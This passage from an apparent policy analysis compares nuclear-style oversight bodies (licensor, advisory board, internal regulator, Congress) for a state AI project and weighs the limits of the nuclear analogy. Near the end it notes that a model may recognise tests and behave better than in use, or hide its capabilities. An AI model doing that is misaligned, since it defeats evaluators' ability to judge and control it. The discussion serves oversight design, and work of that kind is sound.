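| Model and case section | ONR at Aldermaston: British nuclear sites | The safety board: American weapons plants | NASA's technical authorities: crewed spacecraft | The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy: American weapons plants |
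| Access to models | Its own cleared staff test models during training and before use | A legal right to see models, records and staff | Full access from inside the project | Secret briefings; inspectors general can demand records and hire testers |
| Power to halt training or deployment | Can refuse or suspend a licence for either | Can only recommend a halt | Can halt either unless the department's head overrules it | None from day to day; Congress can cut funds or pass a law |
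| Reporting | The project reports incidents within hours; the licensor publishes what secrecy allows | The department must answer advice within days, with copies to Congress | To the department's head, with every overruling sent to Congress | Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year, and at once in an emergency |
| Appointment | President and Senate; fixed terms, and members stay until replaced | The same, with a limit on seats for one party | The department's head, for a long fixed term with a protected budget | Party leaders choose the legislators; President and Senate choose most inspectors general |

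The licensor is the only overseer that could stop the project without persuading someone inside it or getting a law passed. The Board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have similar power, although she bases its appointment rules largely on those of the weapons plants' advisory board. A licensor would need many experts of its own, because a small board that relied on the project's tests would see only what the project chose to measure. Those experts may be hard to find once the project has hired most of the field. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent testing groups such as METR and from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

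An external adviser is easier to reconcile with military command, but AI may develop too fast for formal advice to keep up. At the weapons plants, the board can wait about four months for an answer to a draft recommendation. Schneier and Sanders point out that newer models overtake frontier models within months. The adviser's warning could arrive after the project had moved on to a more capable system.

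An internal regulator would have the best access and could act within hours. It would also report to the same superior as the people responsible for beating China. Notifying Congress each time that superior overruled the regulator would not prevent a bad decision, but it would give the superior a reason to hesitate.

Legislators can question the project's safety and also its purpose, which is outside the technical bodies' proper role. They need expert staff with security clearances, because the project's leaders decide what its briefings include. Inspectors general can help, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they already have authority to investigate a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety, though she doubts that existing offices have enough AI expertise. Their independence is also fragile. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress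 the legally required notice.

### Limits of the nuclear comparison

These designs are mostly based on nuclear institutions. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but Hatz defends using them carefully. She searched academic databases and the web and found 43 English-language works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. These works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

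Her main finding is that many of these works do not depend on the two technologies being alike. They use nuclear history for concepts, for warnings about failed policies and as a reminder that governments once took radical proposals seriously. This is a reasonable defence of the analogy, but her selection of works favours it. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely or making recommendations, so she may have excluded some of its critics. Her review also cannot show how often the comparison misleads researchers.

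Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the atomic bomb, unlike AI, was a government project from the start, and that the government understood the science. The historian Adam Tooze adds in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'") that business people with large conflicts of interest now play the leading roles. A state AI project would therefore begin with people and habits from the companies, and its overseers would probably know less than the staff they were checking. It would also exempt developers from rules that already applied to them, whereas the nuclear weapons plants had never been licensed.

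AI is also much easier to copy. A country with a stolen bomb design still needs reactors and uranium, whereas someone who steals a finished model needs only enough computers to run it. Inspectors can measure the amount and enrichment of uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a data centre contains no physical trace showing whether a computation was permitted. AI overseers would have to monitor computing as it happens and put more weight on preventing theft than reactor inspectors do.

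A reactor regulator can approve construction first and operation later, because an unfuelled reactor cannot melt down. An AI model, however, may become dangerous during training or internal use, long before its public release. Developers can put a model to work before they have finished it, for example by having it write code for its successor. A licence that applied only to release would miss this period, so Hastings-Woodhouse puts several checkpoints inside the development of a single model.

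Safety standards are the hardest part of the comparison. The NRC has a numerical goal for the risk of serious core damage, and engineers broadly agree on how to estimate that risk. There is no accepted method for estimating the chance that people will lose control of an AI model, and experts' guesses differ enormously. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, or hide what it can do. A licensing body with full legal power could still approve a dangerous model because the tests were poor.

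The lack of agreed standards for AI is a reason for caution about licensing it. But nuclear regulation also began without settled standards, and companies applying for licences pushed the Atomic Energy Commission to write them. A state AI project that needs no one's permission would not put that pressure on its overseers.
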